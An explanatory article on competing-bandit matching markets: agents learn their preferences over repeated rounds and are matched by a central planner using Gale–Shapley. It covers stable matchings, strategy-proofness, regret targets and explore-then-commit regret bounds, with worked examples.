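# Multi-agent bandits with strategic agents who learn their preferences and are matched by a central planner

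## What is the matching problem when agents do not know their own preferences?

A matching market pairs the members of two groups, such as students and universities or employers and workers, who have preferences over each other. The classical theory of these markets, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley founded in 1962, assumes that everyone knows their own preferences. Newer research on "competing bandits" drops that assumption for one group, the agents, who learn how much they value each possible partner only by working with that partner over repeated rounds. In the centralised version, a planner collects a ranking from every agent in every round and decides the matches. The agents compete for the same partners and care only about their own results, so they may have reasons to submit rankings that differ from what they believe.

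Online labour platforms such as Upwork and Taskrabbit are the standard example, and they motivated the model in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019). An employer has a steady stream of similar tasks, such as labelling pictures. Workers differ in skill, but employers can judge skill only from finished work, and a single job may turn out unusually well or badly. A worker can take one task at a time and has her own preferences among tasks, based on pay or past experience with similar work. When two employers want the same worker at the same time, she takes the task she prefers. The other employer has to hire someone else, and learns about that worker's skill instead.

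Researchers call the employers "agents", the workers "arms" and the platform the "planner". "Arm" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Das and Kamenica raised the question in 2005, in an empirical study of a dating market where both sides were unsure of their preferences. According to *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship* (2025), Liu and colleagues gave the first theoretical treatment of a market with a planner. They combined older theories of learning and matching.

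### Learning without rivals

An employer with no competitors faces the multi-armed bandit problem. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the basic version, which has K arms and T rounds. In each round the agent picks one arm and receives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The agent sees only this reward, not the rewards the other arms would have given.

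The usual yardstick is regret, the reward an agent gives up by not knowing the best arm from the start:

R(T) = T · μ* − (expected sum, over the T rounds, of the mean rewards of the arms chosen)

Here μ* is the highest mean reward of any arm. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent's average loss per round stays constant, but if regret grows like log T, that loss shrinks towards zero.

Always picking the arm with the best average reward so far is a bad policy. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) points out that the best arm may give a low reward on its first try and never be picked again, in which case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. An agent therefore has to use some rounds to try arms that look inferior.

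Explore-then-commit explores in one block. The agent samples every arm h times and then plays the arm with the best average for the rest of the game. With two arms, exploration adds at most h to the regret, since only half of the 2h exploratory rounds go to the worse arm. Afterwards each average lies within roughly √(log T / h) of the true mean, so a wrong choice adds at most about that much regret in each remaining round. Setting h near T^(2/3) balances the two sources of regret and gives a total of about T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. An agent who knows T and the preference gap Δ, here the difference in mean reward between the best arm and the next best, can choose h to reduce regret to the order of log T. The bound then scales with 1/Δ², because the agent samples clearly inferior arms as often as those close to the best.

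The other standard method uses upper confidence bounds (UCB) and does not require knowing Δ. The agent scores each arm by its average reward plus a margin, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* sets at √(2 log T / n) for an arm with n samples. With T = 10,000, the margin is about 0.43 after 100 samples and 0.21 after 400. The agent plays the arm with the highest score, which may be high because the arm has paid well or because it has few samples. If an arm with few samples turns out to be poor, further samples shrink its margin and its score falls. Regret is at most on the order of the sum, over the inferior arms, of log T divided by each arm's gap. Boursier and Perchet also cite a 1985 result of Lai and Robbins that regret must grow at least as fast as log T for any algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem.

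UCB corrects its own errors only because the agent gets the arm it scores highest. In a market, a rival may get it instead.

### Stable matchings and how to find them

If five employers all do best with the same worker, four of them will never have her regularly, so it makes little sense to measure their learning against the reward she would bring. Matching theory offers another benchmark. A matching gives each agent a different arm. An agent and an arm form a *blocking pair* if each ranks the other above its current partner, where an arm with no partner would accept any agent. A matching is *stable* if it has no blocking pair. Liu and colleagues measure an agent's regret against the arm it holds in a stable matching.

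Stability matters most where nobody can force the participants to accept the result. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2012), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, names it as one of two key properties in market design, because it encourages groups to take part voluntarily. The other is incentive compatibility, which discourages manipulation. Hosseini, Roy and Zhang (2024) also point out in *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work* that participants in a stable matching have no reason to look for partners in a secondary market.

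A small market from Liu and colleagues shows how this works. It has three agents and three arms. Each column of the table gives the true preferences of one of them:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a1 | a2 | a3 | p2 | p1 | p3 |
| Second choice | a2 | a1 | a1 | p3 | p2 | p1 |
| Third choice | a3 | a3 | a2 | p1 | p3 | p2 |

The Gale–Shapley algorithm, also called deferred acceptance, finds a stable matching. Each agent proposes to the arm at the top of its list. An arm with several proposals keeps the agent it ranks highest and rejects the others. Every rejected agent then proposes to the next arm on its list, and the process repeats until there are no more rejections. The result is stable because if an agent prefers some arm to the one it ends up with, that arm has already rejected it for an agent the arm ranks higher. The arm later replaces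 that agent only with one it ranks higher still, so it also prefers its final match to the agent it rejected.

In the three-agent market, p1, p2 and p3 propose to a1, a2 and a3 respectively. There is no conflict, so the algorithm stops after one round and every agent gets their first choice. If the arms propose instead, a1 proposes to p2, a2 to p1 and a3 to p3, again without conflict. This matching is also stable, since every arm gets its favourite agent, but p1 and p2 get their second choices.

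There is no third stable matching. Agent p3 and arm a3 rank each other first, so they form a blocking pair in any matching that separates them. Every stable matching must therefore pair them, which leaves only two ways to match the rest.

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists and that all members of the proposing side agree on which one is best. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, found this somewhat surprising, since students compete for the same colleges yet favour the same stable matching. That matching is the worst stable one for the side receiving proposals. An agent's *agent-optimal match* is the best arm it holds in any stable matching, and its *agent-pessimal match* is the worst such arm. For p1 these are a1 and a2, for p2 a2 and a1, and for p3 both are a3.

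The algorithm takes more steps when an agent ranks the arms incorrectly. Suppose p3 has received high rewards from a1 by chance in a few rounds and now ranks the arms a1, a3, a2, while the other two agents report correctly.

| Step | Proposals | What the arms do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 to a1, p2 to a2, p3 to a1 | a1 keeps p3 and rejects p1; a2 keeps p2 |
| 2 | p1 to a2 | a2 keeps p1 and rejects p2 |
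| 3 | p2 to a1 | a1 keeps p2 and rejects p3 |
| 4 | p3 to a3 | a3 keeps p3, and the algorithm stops |

The outcome is the matching that the arms like best. The mistake does not hurt p3, who still gets a3, but it moves p1 and p2 down to their second choices. Because p3 did not get a1, p3 has learned nothing that would correct the mistake.

### Honesty when preferences are known

In the classical setting, where every agent knows its own ranking and the match happens once, an agent cannot profit by deliberately causing such a change. Dubins and Freedman (1981) proved in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* that a single agent on the proposing side never gets a better partner by misreporting its ranking than by reporting it honestly. Roth independently reached the same conclusion. The agent-proposing algorithm is thus *strategy-proof* for agents, meaning that an honest report is best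 for each of them whatever the others report.

Dubins and Freedman tell the proof as a story about students who apply to universities with one place each. One student, who lies about his preferences, waits in the hall until all the other students have settled. At that point exactly one university has not received an application, and the procedure will end as soon as it gets one. The argument needs a lemma that if the liar extends a short list of applications, the longer list still sets off every application and rejection that the short one did.

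Suppose a false list wins the liar a better university than the honest list would. By the lemma, the liar could remove every university ranked below that one and still win it. The liar prefers every university left on the list to the honest match, so under honest play the liar applies to all of them and is rejected by all of them. But by the lemma, these honest applications must at some point lead a student to apply to the vacant university. The procedure would end there, before the liar had run out of better universities to try, so the honest list would have led to something better than the honest match, which is a contradiction.

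The theorem still holds when the two sides differ in number. A weaker version applies to groups, whose members cannot all do strictly better by lying together. The theorem does not determine how a lie affects other participants. In an example that Dubins and Freedman credit to David Gale, a student falsely names her second choice first. Her own match does not change, but both of her fellow students move up to their first choices. The error of p3 also affects others, but it makes them worse off.

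The receiving side, by contrast, can gain by lying about its preferences. Dubins and Freedman describe a market in which university U truly ranks the students A, B, C and ends up with B if everyone is honest. If U claims to rank them A, C, B, it rejects B in favour of C. B then applies to university V, which drops A to make room, and A applies to U, so U gets its first choice.

Roth showed that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can make it best for everyone on both sides to report their preferences honestly. His proof uses a market of three men and three women with exactly two stable matchings, one that favours the men and one that favours the women. If the procedure selects the men's favourite, one of the women can misstate her ranking so that only the women's favourite remains stable, and the procedure must then select that. If it selects the women's favourite, one of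 the men can misstate his ranking to force the men's favourite.

Requiring stability causes the conflict. Roth also describes a procedure in which the members of one side choose in a fixed order from whoever is left. Nobody gains by lying under this procedure, and no other matching would make some people better off without making anyone worse off, but it can leave blocking pairs.

A designer who insists on stability must therefore choose which side to give no incentive to misreport. With competing bandits, the planner already knows how the arms rank the agents, so only the agents can misreport. Agent-proposing Gale–Shapley removes their incentive to do so, but the theorem covers only a single match in which the agents know their own preferences.

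### The repeated model

Liu and colleagues consider N agents and K arms, with N ≤ K so that there is an arm for every agent. Agent i has a mean reward μ(i, j) from arm j and prefers arms with higher means, but no agent knows its own means. Each arm has a fixed ranking of the agents, which the planner knows but the agents need not know. These rankings may be real preferences, as with workers who like some tasks better than others, or they may represent something more mechanical, such as how skilled each agent is at securing a resource.

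In each round, every agent sends the planner a ranking of all the arms. The planner combines these reports with the arms' rankings of the agents and announces a matching. Each agent then receives its mean reward for its matched arm plus random noise. The noise is 1-sub-Gaussian, which means that the probability of a large deviation satisfies a standard bound for a normal variable with variance 1. Agents do not see one another's rewards or estimates. The difficulty of learning depends on the preference gap Δ, which can be defined over different pairs of arms. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (2025) defines it as the smallest difference between any agent's mean rewards from any two arms.

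The planner does not see the rewards either. A ranking shows that an agent puts a1 above a2, but not by how much or how often the agent has tried a1. Liu and colleagues note that a single learner can use explore-then-commit without knowing Δ, by watching the rewards and ending exploration when the evidence is good enough, but their planner has no rewards to watch. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (2026) describes a centralised problem in which the platform itself receives the noisy feedback. Such a platform does not depend on what the agents choose to report, so most of the strategic problem goes away.

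Liu and colleagues study two planners. One ignores the rankings at first and rotates the agents through the arms, then runs Gale–Shapley once and keeps the resulting matching. The other runs Gale–Shapley in every round, so exploration can only come from the rankings. In both cases, only the agents learn. Markets where the arms must also learn, such as Das and Kamenica's dating market, need further assumptions.

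According to the 2025 survey, real markets, especially large ones, rarely have a platform that assigns everybody, and most research has moved on to agents who choose for themselves. This is a fair objection to assuming a central planner for a freelancing site where employers pick from a list, but some markets do have one. Roth's 1982 example was the programme that assigns most graduating doctors in the United States to hospitals using the rankings they submit. However, each doctor goes through it only once, and the model needs agents who come back many times.

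### What makes the agents strategic

An agent in this model has both an estimate and a report, and the two can differ. *Sequential Blocked Matching* (2021), which treats a related problem where arms stay busy after a match, keeps them formally apart. Each agent maintains an internal ranking based on its rewards so far, and separately follows a report policy, a rule for deciding what to tell the planner. The agent chooses the policy that maximises its own total reward over all the rounds. That is the sense of "strategic" for competing bandits too. (In a neighbouring literature it is the arms that scheme: Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, study arms that may keep part of their reward and disclose only the rest to the learner.)

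Although Gale–Shapley is strategy-proof in each round, an agent that is still learning may have reason to report a ranking that differs from its current estimates. The report determines which arm the agent gets, and the arm determines both the agent's reward this round and what it learns. Suppose p1 has had bad luck with a1 and currently estimates it below a2. If p1 reports that ranking and gets a2, it learns nothing new about a1, even if its estimate is wrong. If p1 ranks a1 first instead, it accepts a lower expected reward now for a chance to discover that a1 is the better arm. This is a misreport under the one-round theory, but it is ordinary exploration for a learner, and ranking arms by upper confidence bounds routinely produces such reports.

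The meaning of "honest" depends on the planner. Liu and colleagues define an honest report as a ranking by average reward when the planner explores first. When the planner runs Gale–Shapley every round, they want agents to stick to ranking by UCB.

Reports also affect what other agents learn. In the three-agent market, p1 loses a1 whenever p3 overrates it, so p1 benefits if p3 tries a1 often enough to learn its true worth. More generally, one agent's ranking changes the others' matches, which change their estimates and the rankings they send later. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent might exploit others' mistakes in this way, and that the possibilities are more varied than in a single round. The theorem of Dubins and Freedman does not cover these possibilities because it holds the other agents' rankings fixed.

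Results about repeated play therefore establish a weaker property than strategy-proofness. Strategy-proofness means that honesty is best whatever the others do, while a procedure is *incentive compatible* if an agent gains little or nothing by departing from it when the others follow it. In this model, the gain is the extra expected reward summed over all T rounds. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (2026) defines incentive compatibility similarly for a market without a planner, where nobody initially knows the true preferences. Its definition holds the other participants' algorithms fixed, so whether an agent gains by deviating depends on which algorithms they use.

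### The difference from collision bandits

Other researchers had already studied bandit learners that share the same arms, mostly with radio in mind, where devices look for good channels and interfere with each other if they transmit on the same one at once. In the standard model of these *collision bandits*, the arms have no preferences, and all the agents who pick the same arm in the same round get nothing. Boursier and Perchet, who survey both fields, write that when the agents in a collision bandit value arms differently, the only difference from competing bandits is what happens at a collision. In competing bandits, the agent whom the arm ranks highest gets the reward, and the others get nothing.

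Giving the arms preferences changes the goal. Researchers on collision bandits usually look for the matching with the highest total reward and measure a single regret for the whole group, but that matching may be unstable when arms have preferences. For example, suppose arms a1 and a2 both rank agent p1 above agent p2. On average, p1 earns 0.6 from a1 and 0.5 from a2, while p2 earns 0.9 from a1 and 0.1 from a2. The total is highest, at 1.4, when p2 is matched with a1 and p1 with a2. But p1 and a1 prefer each other to their partners in this matching, so they form a blocking pair. The only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2, for a total of 0.7. As Liu and colleagues observe, algorithms with guarantees for the best total therefore have no guarantee in markets with preferences on both sides. Regret is also measured separately for each agent, since p2 can earn much less than it would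 in the matching with the best total and still get everything that a stable matching offers.

The two models also differ in how agents can hurt each other. In a collision bandit, any agent can ruin a round for any other by choosing the same arm. Boursier and Perchet describe algorithms that use this threat to deter agents from leaving the agreed strategy. When the agents detect that one of them has left it, they punish everybody from then on. A planner who assigns the arms prevents collisions, so agents can't punish each other this way. Their reasons for reporting well then have to come mainly from the rule that turns rankings into matches.

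## Why compare the agents with repeated Gale–Shapley matching?

Regret measures how far an agent's reward falls short of a target, the reward it could have earned if it had nothing to learn. An oracle that knew every agent's mean rewards from the start could use them to run agent-proposing Gale–Shapley in each round. Because preferences do not change, it would produce the same stable matching every time. An agent's target over T rounds is therefore T times its mean reward from the arm it gets in that matching.

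Liu and colleagues define two versions of regret, one for the best stable arm and one for the worst:

Optimal stable regret of agent i = T · μ(i, agent-optimal match) − (expected sum of agent i's rewards over T rounds)

Pessimal stable regret of agent i = T · μ(i, agent-pessimal match) − (expected sum of agent i's rewards over T rounds)

In the three-agent market, p1's optimal match is a1 and its pessimal match is a2. Suppose p1 earns 0.9 on average from a1, 0.6 from a2 and 0.2 from a3. Over 1,000 rounds, it would expect to earn 900 from always getting a1 and 600 from always getting a2. If p1 instead gets a1 in 400 rounds, a2 in 500 and a3 in 100, it expects to earn 360 + 300 + 20 = 680. Its optimal regret is then 900 − 680 = 220, and its pessimal regret is 600 − 680 = −80.

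The two figures differ by 0.3 for every round played, so the same algorithm can do well on one and badly on the other. If p3 keeps overrating a1, p1 stays with a2 and loses 0.3 per round against the optimal target but nothing against the pessimal one. Liu and colleagues added the pessimal target because this can happen when agents rank arms by UCB. In a market with only one stable matching, the two targets are the same.

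### Why not each agent's favourite arm?

Regret for a single bandit learner is usually measured against its best arm. Muthirayan, Maheshwari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Competing Bandits in Time Varying Matching Markets* that most agents in a market cannot reach this target because their preferences conflict. If several agents share a favourite arm, at most one of them can have it in each round, even if they know all the preferences. Regret measured this way would mostly reflect the scarcity of good arms, and it would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, however well the agents learned.

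A better target is an arm that an agent could keep in spite of its rivals. *Beyond log^2(T) Regret for Decentralized Bandits in Matching Markets* (Basu, Sankararaman and Sankararaman, 2021) justifies stable matchings with a repeated game in which the agents know the preferences and each picks arms to maximise its own total reward. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, no agent can gain by changing its choices while the others keep theirs. According to the paper, the pure equilibria (those without randomisation) are those in which the agents play the same stable matching in every round. All the agents like the equilibrium with the agent-optimal matching best.

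They do not prove this, but the argument for a single round is short. Suppose every agent picks its arm in a stable matching, and one agent considers switching to an arm it likes better. That arm must prefer its current agent, since otherwise the arm and the switching agent would form a blocking pair. The switching agent would lose the contest and earn nothing. If the matching is unstable, an agent in a blocking pair can switch to the arm in that pair and win it. If two agents pick the same arm, the loser can do better by moving to a free arm.

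Over many rounds, the claim holds only if each agent always chooses the same arm. The agents in the three-agent market could also alternate between the two stable matchings. This is an equilibrium too, because no agent could gain by deviating in any round, and p1 would average 0.75 per round, halfway between its two targets. The equilibrium argument therefore supports using stable matchings as the target, but not the optimal one in particular.

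The planner is the reason to compare each agent with its optimal stable match. In Basu and colleagues' game the agents pick arms directly, but here they submit rankings to a planner. Agents who knew their own preferences could do no better in any single round than to report them honestly, and agent-proposing Gale–Shapley would then give each of them its optimal stable match.

### Regret below zero

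A lone learner's expected reward per round cannot exceed the mean reward of its best arm, so its expected regret is never negative. An agent in a market can beat its target because its stable match may not be its favourite arm. It can beat the pessimal target indefinitely. For example, if p1 stays matched with a1, its pessimal regret falls by 0.3 every round. An agent can beat the optimal target only in rounds when the matching is unstable, since no stable matching gives it a better arm.

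Such rounds are common while agents are learning. Suppose three agents all earn 0.9 from a1, 0.6 from a2 and 0.3 from a3 on average, and all three arms rank the agents in the order p1, p2, p3. The only stable matching gives a1 to p1, a2 to p2 and a3 to p3. If the planner begins by rotating the agents through the arms, each agent averages 0.6 per round. That is 0.3 less than p1 would earn from its stable match, the same as p2 would earn and 0.3 more than p3 would earn. Liu and colleagues simulated a market of this kind with 20 agents who ranked arms by UCB, and the lowest-ranked agent again had negative regret.

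An agent can have negative regret without doing well. In the small market, p3 has the lowest target, the reward from its worst arm a3, so its regret can never be positive. Adding up the agents' regrets would also be misleading, because the total is zero during the rotation even though p1 bears the loss from everyone's exploration.

### Would a welfare target be better?

A stable matching can have a lower total reward than an unstable one, as in the earlier comparison with collision bandits. It can also leave some agents worse off than an unstable matching would, without making any agent better off. Suppose that p3 in the original three-agent market truly prefers the arms in the order a1, a3, a2, which was earlier its mistaken ranking. The only stable matching is then p1 with a2, p2 with a1 and p3 with a3. Let p1 and p2 each earn 0.9 from their favourite arm and 0.6 from their second choice,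 and let p3 earn 0.7 from a1 and 0.6 from a3. The stable matching gives each agent 0.6, for a total of 1.8. If p1 and p2 swapped arms, they would each earn 0.9 and p3 would still earn 0.6, for a total of 2.4.

The usual reply is that an unstable matching gives some agents a reason to defect. After the swap, p3 prefers a1 to a3, and a1 ranks p3 above p1. If those two pair up, p1 turns to a2, which drops p2. Then p2 turns to a1, which drops p3, restoring the stable matching. Agent p3 has briefly gained 0.1 per round, while p1 and p2 have each permanently lost 0.3 per round.

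This reply is weaker when the planner's assignments are binding, because p3 can then object to its assignment but not change it, and a target that leaves out the 2.4 is too low.

Another approach keeps stability but chooses among the stable matchings by welfare. Hosseini and Zhang (2024), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, count the utility of the arms as well as the agents. Their utilitarian target is the stable matching with the highest total utility. Their Rawlsian target, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the stable matching in which the worst-off participant has the most. In one of their examples, with four agents and four arms, there are four stable matchings to compare:

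| Stable matching | Each agent gets | Each arm gets | Total | Worst-off participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-optimal | 3.5 | 0.5 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Rawlsian | 2.5 | 1.7 or 1.8 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Utilitarian | 1.5 | 3.0 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Arm-optimal | 0.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.5 |

The agent-optimal matching ties for last place on both measures because it ignores how much the arms gain or lose. This is a serious objection if the arms are workers, but much less so if an arm's "preferences" only describe which agent is best at securing a resource.

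Hosseini and Zhang also show that these targets can be learned when neither side knows its preferences. Their algorithms alternate between rotating everyone through all possible partners and committing to the matching that looks best so far. With N participants on each side, utilitarian regret, summed over all participants, grows like N² log T · log log T. Rawlsian regret, which tracks only the worst-off participant, grows like N log T · log log T. These simple forms hold only for enormous T. The utilitarian one requires T to be at least exp(exp(exp(1/β²))), where β is no more than half the smallest gap between any participant's preferences for two partners. Even with β = 1/2, T would have more than 10²³ digits.

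Welfare targets also require more information than a ranking contains. Hosseini and Zhang give an example with two agents, two arms and two stable matchings:

| Pair | Agent's utility | Arm's utility |
|---|---|---|
| p1 and a1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| p1 and a2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| p2 and a1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| p2 and a2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Matching p1 with a1 and p2 with a2 gives a total of 4.0, and the other matching gives 3.3. Hosseini and Zhang use the example to show that errors in the estimated utilities can lead to the wrong choice even when every ranking is correct.

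In the same example, a strategic agent could manipulate a planner that relied on reported utilities. Agent p1 prefers a2, so it could claim that a2 is worth 1.9 to it instead of 1.1. The second matching would then appear to be worth 4.1, the planner would choose it, and p1 would gain 0.7 per round. Gale–Shapley takes only a ranking of the arms from each agent, so this kind of exaggeration has no effect. That is a good reason for a planner who depends on reports from self-interested agents to accept a target that may have lower welfare.

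### When the target moves

The oracle repeats one matching only because the preferences are fixed. Muthirayan and colleagues give the example of a freelancer whose work suffers because of health or personal problems. In such a market the oracle would have to run Gale–Shapley on the current preferences in each round, and an agent's target becomes the sum of its mean rewards from a changing series of stable matches. (Arms that stay busy, arms without preferences and payments between participants call for other targets again.)

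Muthirayan and colleagues let the agents rank by UCB as before, but every agent discards its data and restarts every H rounds. Let L be the number of times that any agent's mean reward from any arm changes. Each change can increase regret only until the next restart, at most H rounds later, so the changes add at most about L · H regret in total. There are T/H restarts, and learning again after each one adds regret on the order of log H / Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between any agent's mean rewards from two arms at any time. Setting H = √(T/L) balances these two sources of regret and gives pessimal regret of about √(L · T), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on Δ and the size of the market.

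That factor matters in practice. With a million rounds and 100 changes, H is 100 and √(L · T) is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds. But if Δ is 0.1, log H / Δ² is about 460, so the bound on the regret from learning exceeds the length of the block. Requiring a fixed gap also rules out gradual change, because an agent's mean rewards from two arms can never come close to each other, so a preference can reverse only by a sudden jump.

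Muthirayan and colleagues chose the pessimal target, arguing that nobody can keep optimal regret growing more slowly than T without restricting the preferences. This is true when agents rank by UCB, but Liu and colleagues proved that a planner who explores first can do it when preferences are fixed.

Preferences can also change in every round because each round brings new arms, such as the latest jobs on a freelance platform. *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (Lin, Mauras and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the platform sees each arm's features, such as pay and deadline, before it chooses the matching. An agent's value for an arm is a weighted sum of these features. The weights are fixed but unknown, and the platform learns them from noisy rewards that it observes directly. The target in each round is the agent's optimal match given that round's features.

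A tiny change in one agent's values can change this target a lot for the others. In an example from the paper's proofs, all three arms rank the agents p1, p2, p3, and p1 values a1 and a2 almost equally. When p1 slightly prefers a2, p2 gets a1, which is worth 1 to it, and p3 gets a3, which is worth 0. When p1 slightly prefers a1, p2 gets a3, worth 1/8, and p3 gets a2, which is worth 1 in those rounds. The target of p1 hardly changes, while that of p2 falls by 7/8 and that of p3 rises from 0 to 1. An error about p1's weights can therefore greatly reduce another agent's reward even when it barely affects p1's.

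If the features are random draws from fixed distributions, Lin and colleagues' algorithm keeps each agent's optimal regret to the order of log² T / Δ². Here Δ is small enough that, in nearly every round, each agent's values for any two arms differ by more than Δ. Near-ties usually happen occasionally, so Δ has to shrink as T grows. If the probability that the smallest difference is below a given size is at most proportional to that size, the bound becomes about T^(2/3).

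No algorithm can do much better in general. Lin and colleagues prove this with two markets that differ only in how much p1 values a1, by a factor of 1 + T^(−1/3). To tell the markets apart, p1 must try a1 in about T^(2/3) rounds, and each of those rounds adds at least 7/8 to p2's regret. Without that exploration, the algorithm cannot tell whether p1's preference has flipped, and some agent's regret still grows at a rate of roughly T^(2/3).

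Lin and colleagues also consider features chosen by an adversary. Near-ties could then occur in every round, and no algorithm could guarantee low regret against the usual target. They keep that target for rounds with clear preferences and lower it for rounds with near-ties, where an agent's target is a fraction of the best reward it could get in any nearly stable matching. A matching is nearly stable if no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by leaving with a willing arm. Regret against this mixed target is again about T^(2/3), and the fraction they can guarantee with N agents is 1/⌊log₂ N + 2⌋. With four agents, an agent could therefore have no regret in a round with near-ties and still earn only a quarter of the best reward a nearly stable matching could have given it.

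## What regret follows if the planner explores first and then commits?

A planner can limit the loss relative to the agent-optimal target to order log T by finishing all the learning before it makes any lasting match. Liu and colleagues give their first planner the number of rounds T, the arms' rankings of the agents, and a number h, which is how many times each agent will try each arm. For the first hK rounds, the planner rotates the agents through the K arms so that no two agents have the same arm at once. With three agents and three arms, p1 goes through a1, a2, a3 while p2 goes through a2, a3, a1 and p3 goes through a3, a1, a2, and then the cycle repeats.

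The planner ignores the rankings that agents send during the rotation. After the rotation, it collects one ranking from each agent, runs agent-proposing Gale–Shapley once, and keeps the resulting matching for the remaining T − hK rounds.

### The regret bound

Let d(i, j) be the amount by which agent i's mean reward from its optimal match exceeds its mean reward from arm j. It is negative if the agent likes arm j better than its match. Let d_max(i) be the largest of these differences for agent i, and let Δ be the smallest positive one for any agent and any arm. If all agents rank the arms by average reward, then Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives:

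Optimal stable regret of agent i ≤ h · (sum of d(i, j) over all arms) + (T − hK) · d_max(i) · NK · exp(−hΔ²/4)

The first term is the exact regret from the rotation, which can be negative. The second covers the risk of committing to a bad matching. A larger h raises the first term for most agents and shrinks the second.

This Δ involves only the gaps between an agent's optimal match and arms that are worse for that agent. If an agent's match is its third choice, the gap between its third and fourth choices matters, but the gap between its first and second does not. Each agent's bound depends on the smallest relevant gap across all agents.

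### Which mistakes matter

Gale–Shapley can return a good matching even if the agents get much of their rankings wrong. Liu and colleagues call a ranking *valid* if every arm placed above the agent's optimal match is truly better than that match. Suppose an agent's true ranking of five arms is a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 and its optimal match is a3. The ranking a2, a1, a3, a5, a4 is valid despite two swaps. The ranking a3, a5, a4, a2, a1 is also valid, because nothing is placed above a3. The ranking a1, a4, a3, a2, a5 is invalid, because it places a4 above a3 even though a4 is worse.

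If all the rankings are valid, every agent gets an arm at least as good as its optimal match. The proof begins by showing that the true agent-optimal matching is also stable under the submitted rankings. Suppose an agent ranks some arm above its partner in that matching. The ranking is valid, so the agent truly prefers that arm. Since the matching is stable under the true preferences, the arm must have a partner that it prefers to this agent, so the agent and the arm cannot form a blocking pair.

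Agent-proposing Gale–Shapley gives each agent the best arm it could have in any matching that is stable under the submitted rankings. The true agent-optimal matching is stable under those rankings, so each agent gets either its optimal match or an arm it ranked higher. By validity, any arm it ranked higher is truly better.

An agent can therefore get a better match than its optimal match. In the earlier example where p3 truly prefers a1 to a3, the only stable matching gives each agent 0.6. If p3 mistakenly ranks a3 first, its ranking is still valid, since a3 is its optimal match. Gale–Shapley then produces the unstable matching in which p1 and p2 earn 0.9 each, and no agent has positive regret.

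Low regret therefore does not prove that the planner has found a stable matching, as *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2025) points out. The paper uses the same rotation but aims to identify the agent-optimal matching with probability at least 1 − δ. For rewards between 0 and 1, each agent samples each arm 2 log(2KN/δ) / Δ² times, where Δ is now the smallest difference between any agent's mean rewards from any two arms. With two agents, two arms, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, each agent samples each arm 1,337 times. The formula does not include T because the aim is to identify the matching correctly once, regardless of how much regret a mistake would cause later.

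### The chance of an invalid ranking

For a ranking to be invalid, some arm that is worse than the agent's optimal match must have a higher average after h samples of each. The true difference is at least Δ. The standard bound for a normal variable with variance 2/h applies to the noise in the difference between the two averages, so the probability that noise reverses the order is at most exp(−hΔ²/4). (Liu and colleagues state their lemma with hΔ²/2 in the exponent, but their proof gives hΔ²/4, which is also what the theorem uses.)

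Each of the N agents compares its match with fewer than K worse arms, so the probability that anyone submits an invalid ranking is at most NK · exp(−hΔ²/4). An agent can have positive regret after the rotation only if someone submits an invalid ranking, in which case agent i loses at most d_max(i) in each remaining round. Adding the regret from the rotation gives the theorem.

Liu and colleagues choose

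h = (4/Δ²) · log(1 + TΔ²N/4),

or h = 1 if this is smaller. The exponential is then 1/(1 + TΔ²N/4), and the whole second term is at most 4K · d_max(i) / Δ², however large T is. Only the rotation adds regret that grows with T, and its length grows like log T. (The published bound multiplies the second term by a logarithm as well, which this choice of h makes unnecessary.)

With two agents, two arms and T = 100,000, h is about 2,487 when Δ = 0.1, so the rotation takes about 5% of the rounds. When Δ = 0.05, h is about 7,738 and the rotation takes over 15%. Halving Δ multiplies h by 3.1 rather than 4 because the logarithm gets smaller.

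### How one agent's small gap costs another

A second example from Liu and colleagues has two agents and two arms. Agent p1 prefers a1, p2 prefers a2, and both arms prefer p1. The only stable matching gives each agent its favourite arm. Agent p1's mean rewards are Δ from a1 and 0 from a2, and p2's are 0 from a1 and γ from a2.

After the rotation, p1 gets whichever arm it ranks first and p2 gets the other, regardless of p2's own ranking. If p1 wrongly ranks a2 first, it loses Δ in every remaining round, while p2 loses γ, which may be far more. Jordan, Mania and Liu use this example in their lecture slides *Two-sided markets and bandits* to show that one agent's need to explore can raise another's regret.

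Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*, work out the regret exactly for normally distributed rewards with variance 1. The probability that p1 ranks the arms wrongly is Φ(−Δ√(h/2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This gives:

Regret of p2 = hγ + (T − 2h) · γ · Φ(−Δ√(h/2))

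The formula for p1 is the same with Δ in place of γ. With γ = 1, T = 100,000 and Liu and colleagues' choice of h, the results are:

| p1's gap Δ | h | Chance that p1 is wrong | Regret of p1 | Regret of p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 760 | 0.005% | 153 | 765 |
| 0.1 | 2,487 | 0.02% | 251 | 2,507 |
| 0.05 | 7,738 | 0.09% | 391 | 7,817 |

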